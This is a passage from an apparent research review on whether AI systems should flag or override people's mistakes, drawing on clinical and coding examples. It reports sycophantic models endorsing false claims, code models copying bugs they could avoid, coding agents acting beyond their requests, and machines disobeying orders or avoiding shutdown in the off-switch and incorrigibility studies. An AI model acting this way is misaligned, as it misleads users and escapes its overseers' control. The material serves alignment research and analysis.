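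OpenAI has since added such tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers (lower is better). In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the improvement is large.

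How much sycophancy remains depends heavily on the test. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from advanced mathematics competitions, altered them so that the statement to prove was false, and asked models for a proof. GPT-5 did best, but still gave a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time. In some of these cases, the model may have missed the error rather than been reluctant to mention it. Models have since become much better at mathematics, which should help them spot errors but won't necessarily make them more willing to mention them.

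Personal advice is a different test because there is often no fact to check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more.

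This last result complicates the case for flagging. If people favor models that agree with them, a developer that relies on ratings or repeat visits has a reason to train its models to flag fewer mistakes, whatever its published rules require.

More recent figures from OpenAI cover the whole Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 short conversations, each written to check one rule. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. GPT-5.3 Instant passed 84% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, about as well as the earlier GPT-5 models.

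The newer models improved on honesty and transparency, among other areas. But the pass rate combines honesty with matters such as tone and formatting, so it doesn't measure sycophancy alone, and one of the tested models did the grading. Guo and Wolfe also warn that the conversations are simple and everyday, and they caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. A user who argues back for an hour puts more pressure on a model than these short exchanges do.

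### Whether people heed the flag

A flag prevents a mistake only if the person reads it, judges it correctly and acts on it. Many flags arrive when people are busy and have already made up their minds. Critics consider this the main weakness of flagging.

The emergency cases in the *Science* study show how much depends on the person. Suppose the AI and the physician are both right in 37 cases out of 100, only the AI is right in 43, only the physician is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. The split is invented, but it matches the published averages of 80% and 47%. Now suppose the AI shows the physician its diagnosis whenever they disagree. Let h be the share of sound flags that the physician accepts, and f the share of false flags. If flags make no difference where both are wrong, then

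correct diagnoses = 37 + 43h + 10(1 − f)

A physician who ignores every flag still gets 47 diagnoses right. One who accepts every flag gets 80 right, the same as the AI alone. One who judges every flag correctly gets 90. A physician who accepts half of the sound flags and a tenth of the false ones gets between 67 and 68 right, far better than working alone but worse than handing the diagnosis to the AI. To do better than the AI while accepting a tenth of the false flags, the physician would have to accept about 80% of the sound ones.

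People who favour flagging reply that h and f depend on what the message contains and when it appears. "Are you sure?" gives a doctor nothing to judge. If the message includes the recorded viral diagnosis and points out that nobody has entered the child's breathing rate, the doctor knows what to check, and may find a reason to keep the antibiotic after counting the breaths. It also helps if the message appears before the doctor has told the mother what to expect.

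A more persuasive message may lead people to accept more false flags as well as more sound ones, so it is not necessarily better. Experiments on AI persuasion suggest that this risk is real, since fluent systems can change people's minds whether or not they are right. A developer who counts only how often people accept flags could mistake persuasiveness for success. It is more useful to measure acceptance of sound and false flags separately, which requires someone to establish afterwards who was right.

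Researchers can also measure the overall effect of flags directly by giving them to some clinicians and not others, then comparing the care each group gives. Kenyan clinics did this with a tool called AI Consult.

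## The case for acting on what the person wants and correcting the mistake

A doctor prescribing for a child may click the wrong drug in a menu and then dismiss the warning out of habit, so the child gets the wrong drug even though the software detected the mistake. Software that corrected the order itself would prevent this. People who favour correction argue that an order is only evidence of what someone wants, and that a machine with better evidence should act on that evidence instead.

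### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person does.

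The machine always works to increase the person's reward. If it watches people get coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The person also has a reason to teach the machine, because both will receive more reward if it better understands what the person wants.

In one example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A machine watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Without the machine, they should make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00.

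But if the machine expects people to choose this way, it can infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It estimates θ as 0.25, the middle of that range, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to the person, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own choice but gain about 4 from the machine's. Under the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

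One of each is a small mistake when judged by itself, but a system that flagged it would be objecting to a hint the person gave on purpose.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program people to play their half of such a strategy. A machine can also infer more from people's actions than they meant to convey. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a machine that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to learn whether walking on the grass is acceptable. If it assumes the person is just going somewhere, it learns little about the grass from the route. If it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes that the grass is probably off limits, because a teacher would have walked on it to show that it was acceptable.

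Milli and Dragan tested both assumptions on the routes that 60 people took across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Machines that assumed teaching did worst with people who were not teaching, and had no advantage even with people who were. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) offers more hope for teaching. It identifies a class of assistance games in which the machine can work out the goal in a single step, provided that each side reasons about how the other thinks. The earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that ordinary users will reason this way.

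### When a machine should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to a machine that takes orders. At each step the person orders an action, and the machine decides whether to carry it out. The paper argues that a self-driving car should certainly hand control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. The idea dates back to at least 1970, when "Do What I Mean" software was correcting programmers' errors.

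The researchers assume that the person is noisily rational, which means that

probability of ordering action a ∝ exp(Q(a) ÷ β)

where Q(a) is the value of the action to the person, including its later consequences, and β is the degree of randomness. When β is close to 0, the person almost always orders the best action. When β is very large, every order is about equally likely. In between, people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones.

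Real instructions can be very noisy. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in which eight people supervised simulated robots during training and tended to step in when a robot stopped making progress. By the standard of fully trained robots, the person's action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

Milli and colleagues then define two quantities:

obedience = probability that the machine carries out the order

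autonomy advantage = average of (value of what the machine does − value of what the person ordered)

A machine that follows every order has an autonomy advantage of exactly zero, so it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that the best possible machine does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It uses all the orders it has received so far to calculate the expected value of every available action, then picks the action with the highest. Carrying out the latest order is always an option, so the machine disobeys only when another action has a higher expected value. If its model of the person is correct, disobeying in those cases leads to better results on average than obeying would.

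The machine that best serves a person's preferences obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Such a person's order is the best action under every set of preferences that fits their orders so far, so the machine has no reason to do anything else. If the person sometimes errs, the machine eventually learns enough about their preferences to recognise mistaken orders and stops obeying them. The argument for full obedience also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, even a machine that assists a perfectly rational person will sometimes do best to avoid being switched off.

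As an example of the theorem, suppose a doctor treats a series of children with viral coughs. The doctor wants either to avoid antibiotics in these cases or to prescribe them for reassurance, and the software initially treats the two as equally likely. The choice that fits the doctor's wishes is worth 2, the other is worth 0, and β is 1. The doctor then orders what they want with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 88%, and makes a mistake the other 12% of the time.

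If the first order is for amoxicillin, the odds are 7.4 to 1 that the doctor wants it, and the software obeys. Suppose instead that the doctor orders no antibiotic for the first two children and amoxicillin for the third. The third order cancels out one of the first two, so the odds are 7.4 to 1 that the doctor wants to avoid antibiotics, and the software withholds the drug. Over many patients, it learns what the doctor wants and corrects every mistake. It eventually obeys 88% of orders, and its autonomy advantage settles at 0.12 × 2, or about 0.24 per order.

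The software starts disobeying after only three orders because the model is so simple. It assumes that the doctor has one of two aims, which stays the same for every child, and that the doctor's errors are random. A doctor who wrongly believes that most of these coughs are bacterial would order amoxicillin repeatedly. The software cannot tell a bias from a preference by behaviour alone, so it would conclude that the doctor wants antibiotics for viral coughs. When the doctor occasionally made the sound decision not to prescribe them, the software would change it to a needless prescription.

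### When the model leaves something out

Milli and colleagues ran simulations to test what happens when the machine's model is wrong. The person chose among ten actions, each described by ten features, and cared about each feature to a different degree. The machine used maximum likelihood to find the preferences that made the person's orders most probable, then acted on those preferences.

With the right list of features, the machine's advantage rose towards the maximum possible. Its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. More erratic people had more to gain in the end, but the machine took longer to learn from them because their orders were noisier evidence.

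When the model omitted features that the person cared about, the machine disobeyed more often than it should have, and its advantage could fall below zero, meaning the person would have been better off with a machine that did as it was told. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the machine followed more orders than it would have with the correct model and still reached the maximum advantage.

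In the clinic, for example, suppose the doctor never slips, and gives amoxicillin to one child in ten with a viral cough because those families live a day's journey away. The software has the diagnosis but not the family's address, so after a few patients it treats every order for amoxicillin as a slip and withholds the drug. It is wrong about a tenth of all orders and loses 2 each time, so its autonomy advantage is −0.2 per order.

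If the system had the addresses, it could learn to obey. If it also recorded something irrelevant, such as the colour of the child's coat, it would have another possible explanation for an unusual order and would be slower to dismiss the order as a mistake. As it received more orders, it would learn that coat colour doesn't matter.

The researchers propose a test for missing features. The machine obeys all of its early orders (the first ten in the simulation), then checks separately for each one whether any preferences its model allows could make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing something, and the machine should keep obeying. In the simulation, a machine that used the test did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test would not help in the clinic, however, because a wish to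 reassure parents could explain any single order for amoxicillin.

Milli and colleagues also found that a maximum-likelihood machine makes the same choices even if its value for β is wrong, whereas the theoretically optimal machine may not. They conclude that developers should aim in the long run for machines that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that machines should err on the side of obedience for now.

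Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, thinks people also need a way to stop the machine that works even if its model is wrong. In Carey's example, there is a one in ten chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the machine counts a heavy loss as a gain. In half of those cases the person loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, and the most the person can ever gain is 2. Allowing the person to order a shutdown makes no difference, because the faulty machine calculates that it should carry on. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey that order, the person can gain 0.9 on average, as long as the machine can't avoid being given the order.

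Carey also points out that a trial period can miss an error. If the machine gives two different actions the same label, it will predict every order correctly during the trial and may then carry out the wrong action. Software that used the same code for a child's dose and an adult's dose would have this fault.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had built assistants only for assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained one for a game based on the block-building video game *Minecraft*, where the goal is to build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the person sees the blueprint, but both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. Each correct action earns the pair a point and each incorrect one loses them a point.

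A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action from what has happened so far. A search procedure then uses those predictions to simulate possible moves and choose among them.

The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Two simulated players that chose the best or nearly the best action predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. As in the *Overcooked* experiment, practice with a realistic model of people worked best. Here, the realistic simulated players combined planning with imitation of five real people.

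The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict a builder's next action and acted only when confident. The other had further training to imitate an expert human assistant, much as developers fine-tune language models on good responses. Each assistant then helped a simulated player build houses the assistant had not seen.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
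|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the better imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

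Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls one block too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

This is a large improvement over imitation, but the task suits an assistant that acts without asking, because the player can see every block it places and immediately break a wrong one. The players were also following a blueprint, so the study tested how well the assistant inferred a goal, not whether it should replace a choice someone had made deliberately. The researchers did not compare the assistant with one trained on human ratings, as current chatbots are.

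Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a task the assistant cannot see, and after the conversation another model would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For a coding assistant, the task could be to pass a set of hidden tests, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had not noticed.

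*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which a small language model learns from whole conversations with a simulated user who has a particular intent. The reward comes from either a separate judge or the simulated user. Rewards from the simulated user could encourage flattery, as human ratings can.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. The person's wishes can change from one round to the next, unlike the doctor's in the clinic example. In the long run, the person and the AI together earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely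 held conjecture in computer science is false.

A clinic could not easily meet the guarantee's conditions. The doctor would have to follow a prescribed algorithm too, and the software would need feedback after each order on how well the result had served the doctor's aims.

### Who pays when the machine is wrong

Some researchers want machines that refuse or question an order without taking over completely. The robot described in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys, in case the command was a mistake. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) recommends assistance games for deciding when a machine should refuse.

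*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when it is not safe. The robot stays put, but its designers should give the owner a way to override the refusal. The refusal still corrects the owner's mistake, because an owner who does nothing further remains on the kerb, but the owner notices the correction immediately and can reverse it.

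Many corrections are harder to notice or take more work to reverse. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions between developers and AI coding agents. In about 10% of the failures, the agent did more than the developer had asked, such as changing code when asked only to explain it. In 39% of these cases, it had also misread what the developer wanted. Developers took over in 13% of all the cases where the agent did too much, a higher rate than for any other type of failure, probably because clicking undo was easier than describing what to reverse.

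Help from a machine can also reduce people's sense of control, even when the machine has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards objects while software blended its own movements with theirs. The software had the correct target from the start. The more control it took, the shorter the arm's path became, but the less people felt they were moving it themselves. When participants could set the software's share of control, its average was close to half in 54% of trials. That was also the initial setting, so some participants may have left it unchanged.

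The difference between correcting and flagging matters most when the machine has misjudged what someone wants. A doctor can dismiss a false flag in a few seconds. If the clinic's software wrongly replaces an order for amoxicillin, the child goes without the drug, and the doctor may not know. The doctor might find out if the child gets worse and the parents come back, but this doctor ordered the drug because the family lives too far away to return.

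## Which human mistakes a trained model repeats and which it can catch

A system can flag or correct a mistake only if it has learned something better than the mistake. For a model trained on human behaviour, this depends largely on whether people make the same mistakes. When their mistakes differ, each one stands out against everyone else's choices, but a mistake that most people make looks like normal practice.

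### Code models that continue a bug

Programming is a good place to study how models repeat human mistakes because researchers can run a program to check whether it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a set of OpenAI models that learned to predict the next token of public code from GitHub. Descendants of these models powered GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant.

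The researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems. The bugs were common ones, such as a count that is off by one or a single mistyped character, and the code often ran without an error message but gave the wrong answer. The researchers then showed Codex three problems with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong, followed by a new problem to solve.

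Across 158 problems, Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to some prompts to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped a little but did not close the gap.

Chen and colleagues call this misalignment rather than incompetence, and give a test for telling the two apart. A model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. They count a model as capable of something if a better prompt or a little extra training is enough to bring out the ability.

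Codex met the first condition because it wrote better code after correct examples. The researchers assumed it could meet the second, detecting an instruction to write correct code, with a little extra training. They did not run that training, so this part of the argument is weaker.

Codex may have been unable to write good code after the buggy examples, since a model can perform badly on any input that differs from its training data. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose kinds of bugs that are common there.

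Codex could reasonably be doing worse after buggy examples because unusual input confuses it, rather than because it imitates the bugs. An experiment could test this with examples that are just as unusual but contain no bugs. If Codex did equally badly after those, confusion would be the better explanation. However, the effect grows with model size, which favours imitation, since larger models generally cope better with unfamiliar input. They are also better at predicting what a programmer will write next, and one who has just made three subtle errors will probably make another.

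A confused model needs more skill before it can warn anyone about a bug, but a model that is imitating a careless programmer may already have that skill. Chen and colleagues suggest labelling the training code by quality and then asking the model for high-quality code, or training the model on human ratings.

In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in finished solutions to other problems. But a coding assistant will often encounter a bug in the function the programmer wants it to finish. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, tested this situation on CodeGen and InCoder, two families of code models from 2022.

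One set of test problems started from working solutions. In each, one operator was replaced with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus, and everything after a point below the change was deleted. The model had to write the rest. In one example, a function should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, but the half-written code subtracts each transaction from the balance instead of adding it. A second set used real errors from programs that people had submitted to coding contests and later fixed.

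The table shows how often the finished program passed its tests, as a range across four models.

| What the model received | Swapped operators | Real contest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct half-written code | 41.1–54.9% | 24.1–37.8% |
| Half-written code with a bug | 0.5–3.1% | 1.2–4.3% |
| Problem without the half-written code | 3.9–9.3% | 2.9–8.6% |

Results fall from the first row to the second partly because the model could only add lines after the bug, and sometimes no addition can fix the program. The last row is a fairer comparison. All four models did worse with the buggy code than with no code, so they would have been more useful if they had ignored what the programmer had written.

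When Dinh and colleagues ran a separate repair program on the finished code, the success rate on code with swapped operators rose to between 22.5% and 25.2%. The repair program had an advantage because it was designed for this type of error. Still, the result suggests that a tool that can only continue a programmer's code will have trouble handling a mistake in it.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested models on 546 bugs that programmers had made and later fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code before the faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with both the original bug and the fix. In one case, the original code read the first of two paths twice instead of reading both, and GPT-3.5 repeated the mistake.

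The seven models were CodeGen and GPT-3.5 (both 2022), GPT-4 and CodeLlama (2023), and Gemma, StarCoder2 and GPT-4o (2024). On average, a model's line was correct or closer to the repair in 151 cases, identical to the bug or closer to it in 149, and similar to neither in the other 246.

The near matches are weak evidence, because a bug and its repair may differ by only a few characters. The exact matches are stronger evidence. GPT-4o wrote an exact copy of the repaired line 151 times and of the old bug 152 times. Across all seven models, about 40% of the buggy lines were exact copies of the original bug. GPT-4 produced exactly the right code for 12.3% of the lines with a history of bugs and 29.9% of ordinary lines with a similar structure.

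GPT-4o had probably seen both the faulty and the repaired versions of these projects in training, so some of the repetition is likely to be memory of particular files rather than a learned habit that many programmers share. But Guo and colleagues found similar patterns with newer bugs, which the models were less likely to have seen.

The newest model in these main comparisons, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024. Developers now also reward models for code that passes tests, so the rates above are a poor guide to current assistants. None of the experiments asked the model to point out the bug. Guo and colleagues told the models to return only code, without additional comments, so the models could not flag it. The studies do show that training a model to predict code can lead it to repeat mistakes it has the skill to avoid.

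### How a copy can beat the people it copied

Imitation can also remove mistakes. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used scores on a personality test to judge whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that weighted the test scores to predict that psychologist's judgements. The formula was usually a little more accurate about the patients than the psychologist it copied. In 1971 Robyn Dawes reported a similar result for a university committee that selected graduate students.

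The reason is that people do not apply their own rules consistently. A psychologist may be tired, or may read the same scores differently on Monday and Friday, and the formula leaves these variations out. If they are pure noise, then

judge's accuracy = formula's accuracy × judge's consistency

where each accuracy is a correlation with the truth, and consistency is the correlation between the judge's decisions and the formula's. A judge with an accuracy of 0.40 and a consistency of 0.80 would yield a formula with an accuracy of 0.50.

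The formula can do worse than the judge if the judge's variations reflect useful information. For example, a psychologist may depart from the usual rule because of something the patient said that the test scores leave out. The formula also keeps the judge's biases, so if the psychologist always gives too much weight to one score, the formula will too.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found the same effect in a neural network that learned chess from the written moves of human games. They trained three versions on games from the site Lichess, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. The network was trained only to predict the next characters in the record of a game, without access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

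How well the network played depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it chooses each move as often as it predicts players would. At a temperature close to 0, it almost always chooses the move it predicts is most likely. The researchers measured its strength in 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the versions trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the first at about 1450. Both were therefore stronger than any player they had learned from. The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

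Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement with a short proof. Suppose several players contribute equally to the data. A network that has learned perfectly gives each move the average of the probabilities that the players give it:

copy's probability of a move = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) ÷ k

If the network picks moves in the same proportions as the players it learned from, its average result equals the average of theirs, which cannot be better than the best player's. Lowering the temperature changes this because the network then plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted. Weak players often blunder in different ways, so no single blunder gets many votes and a sound move gets the most.

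Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few important positions. The estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one serious error.

The version trained on players rated up to 1500 is the more instructive case for flagging. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. If so, the mistakes that remain at 1500 are largely shared by players at that level, so a vote among them cannot remove those mistakes.

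Their supporting evidence is that players' choices in the same position varied less in the data with higher rating limits. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the comparison covers only three sets of games and only positions that many games share, mostly near the beginning or end. They also say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a network can find solutions that human experts can't.

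Voting also failed in the study of Java bugs. Guo and colleagues collected one completion from each of their seven models and kept the one most similar to the others. Of the chosen lines that resembled either the bug or its repair, 51% on average were correct, about the same as without the vote. Voting among models will not help much if they have all learned the same faulty line.

### Other ways to improve on the experts

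Voting is one of three routes that Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. To test them, the researchers invented many facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

Researchers call the voting route skill denoising. In one test, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and held randomly chosen wrong beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. Most experts could be wrong about a fact, as long as the correct answer was more common than any single wrong one.

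Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are rarely so scattered, since people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still do well through a second mechanism, skill selection, if people tend to write about what they know.

Suppose one doctor makes the right decision for 90% of coughs and 50% of rashes, and another for 50% of coughs and 90% of rashes. If coughs and rashes are equally common, each doctor is right 70% of the time overall. If each doctor treats 80% of the patients in their stronger area, a model that copies the records in proportion will be right in

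0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

of cases, which beats both doctors without any voting. If they shared all the patients equally, the copy would score 70%. The improvement depends on the better doctor supplying more of the records.

In the experiments, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy this way even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own areas. This may be how a language model learns the guideline on antibiotics, because specialists write a large share of the detailed text on the subject. A clinic's prescribing records are less favourable because the doctors who treat the most coughs supply the most examples, whether or not they treat them well.

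In the third route, skill generalisation, the model combines knowledge that no single expert has in full. For example, if one expert knows where a fictional person was born and another knows who governs that place, the model has to name the governor of the person's birthplace. The best version that answered directly was right 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a method that guessed from simple patterns. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, accuracy rose above 60%.

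This third route matters for flagging because a warning often requires combining facts from separate texts. A model might learn from one text that an illness is viral and from another that antibiotics do not work on viruses, then object to an antibiotic prescription for that illness that nobody had criticised in writing. Abreu and colleagues used small models from 2019 and 2024, so their percentages are weak evidence of how well current models do this.

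### When most people make the same mistake

Voting can fix some mistakes but not others. Suppose 100 clinicians each decide the same ten cases, choosing between two treatments in each. In eight cases, 70% of the clinicians choose the right treatment. In the other two, only 30% do, perhaps because most of them learned the same outdated rule.

| Share of correct decisions | Eight cases | Two cases | All ten |
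|---|---|---|---|
| Average clinician | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Copy that answers in the same proportions | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Copy that always gives the commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The model that gives the most common answer does much better than the average clinician overall, but it always gets the last two cases wrong. More records would not help, because they would only give the model a more precise estimate of what most clinicians do.

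Now suppose this copy flags every decision that differs from its own answer. The clinicians make 1,000 decisions, of which 380 are mistakes. The copy flags the 240 mistakes in the eight cases where most clinicians are right. It misses the other 140, which are in the last two cases, where most clinicians are wrong. In those two cases it also wrongly flags the 60 correct decisions.

80% of its flags are sound, which would be a good result for warning software. But if every clinician followed every flag, nobody would get the last two cases right. A model that has learned only what people usually do can flag someone who departs from their peers, but it will miss mistakes that the peers share and flag the few people who avoid them.

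The result would be different if there were more treatments to choose from and the mistakes were scattered among them. If 30% of clinicians chose the right treatment and no more than 20% chose any one wrong treatment, the most common answer would be correct and the system could catch the mistakes. Whether a system can catch mistakes therefore depends more on whether people make the same mistake than on how many people make one.

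Asking other clinicians to check the flags may not reveal the problem. Suppose three reviewers, who make the same errors as everyone else, judge each flag independently and the majority decides. In all ten cases, each reviewer has a 70% chance of siding with the system. The chance that at least two of them do so is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

The panel would therefore approve about 78% of the sound flags and about 78% of the false ones.

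### Alerts for unusual orders

Hospitals have tried checking real prescriptions with software that learns from past records what clinicians usually do for similar patients and raises an alert when an order is very unusual. Most alerting software instead follows rules that experts write, such as a list of drugs that are dangerous together.

Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built such a system from the records of 4,486 patients who had had heart surgery. Each morning, the software used a patient's record to estimate the probability of each of several hundred possible drug and laboratory orders over the next day. It then compared these estimates with what the clinicians did:

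anomaly score = 1 − P(action | patient's record)

The action could be giving a drug or failing to order a test. The score would be 0.05 if clinicians had taken the same action for 95% of similar patients, and 0.90 if they had done so for only 10%. The software raised an alert only if the score was high on two consecutive days' records, which removed some alerts about orders that soon stopped looking unusual.

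Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 of the alerts in groups of three, and at least two of the three judged the alert useful in 55% of cases. That rate rose from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest, which flagged the most unusual actions. Alerts about missing laboratory tests were most often judged useful (66%), followed by alerts about drugs that clinicians had unexpectedly continued (49%) and missing drugs (40%).

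One useful alert concerned a patient who took levothyroxine, a thyroid drug. The hospital had ordered a week's supply, the patient stayed longer than expected, and nobody renewed the order. The method should catch this sort of mistake, because clinicians usually continue the drug and rarely have a reason to stop it.

A false alert recommended heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient two days after surgery. Most such patients receive it, but this one had gone back to surgery because of persistent bleeding. That information was only in the written notes, which the software did not use. *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach*, a study of missing drug orders in intensive care, also acknowledges that unusual care may be intended and justified.

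The researchers deliberately selected more of the strong alerts, and the reviewers read old records instead of receiving alerts at work, so the 55% is not an estimate for everyday use. Reviewers also disagreed often. Two physicians agreed about an alert's usefulness 59% to 80% of the time, depending on the pair.

Later studies tested a commercial system called MedAware on a larger scale. In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff and colleagues (2017) ran it on five years of records for 747,985 patients from practices affiliated with two academic medical centres, which produced 15,693 alerts. The researchers checked 300 patients' charts and judged three-quarters of the alerts valid. According to *Better medicine through machine learning*, 75% of those valid alerts were clinically useful, or about 56% of all the alerts checked, which is close to the figure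 for the heart-surgery patients.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes two further tests of MedAware. At two academic medical centres in Boston, reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of its alerts clinically valid, and the centres' existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Segal and colleagues studied the system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel in 2019. It raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based software, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions.

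These results support the idea that a departure from usual practice is often a mistake. But reviewers in these studies assessed only the alerts the software raised. The software would not have flagged a mistake that most clinicians make, so the rates don't measure how many such mistakes it missed. In the ten-case example, a reviewer who always knew the right treatment would find 80% of the flags valid and never see the 140 missed mistakes.

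The Finnish private clinics gave antibiotics in 81% of bronchitis cases despite the guideline. If a system learned from their records with the diagnosis as its only input, prescribing an antibiotic would have an anomaly score of 0.19 and withholding it would score 0.81. Hauskrecht and colleagues used scores in that range for their strongest alerts, so the system would warn the doctor who followed the guideline.

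A system trained on records from the Finnish emergency department, where the rate was 11%, would give a prescription a score of 0.89 and flag it. The formula is the same, so the developer's choice of whose records to use determines which doctor gets flagged. To choose well, the developer needs evidence from outside the records about which group treats children better.

Clinicians' reactions to alerts are a poor source of evidence about mistakes that most clinicians share. Developers can train a filter on past overrides to hide alerts that clinicians are likely to dismiss. But if most doctors wrongly believe that bronchitis needs an antibiotic, they will dismiss correct warnings against prescribing one, and the filter will learn to hide those warnings. Data on patients' later outcomes can expose a shared mistake.

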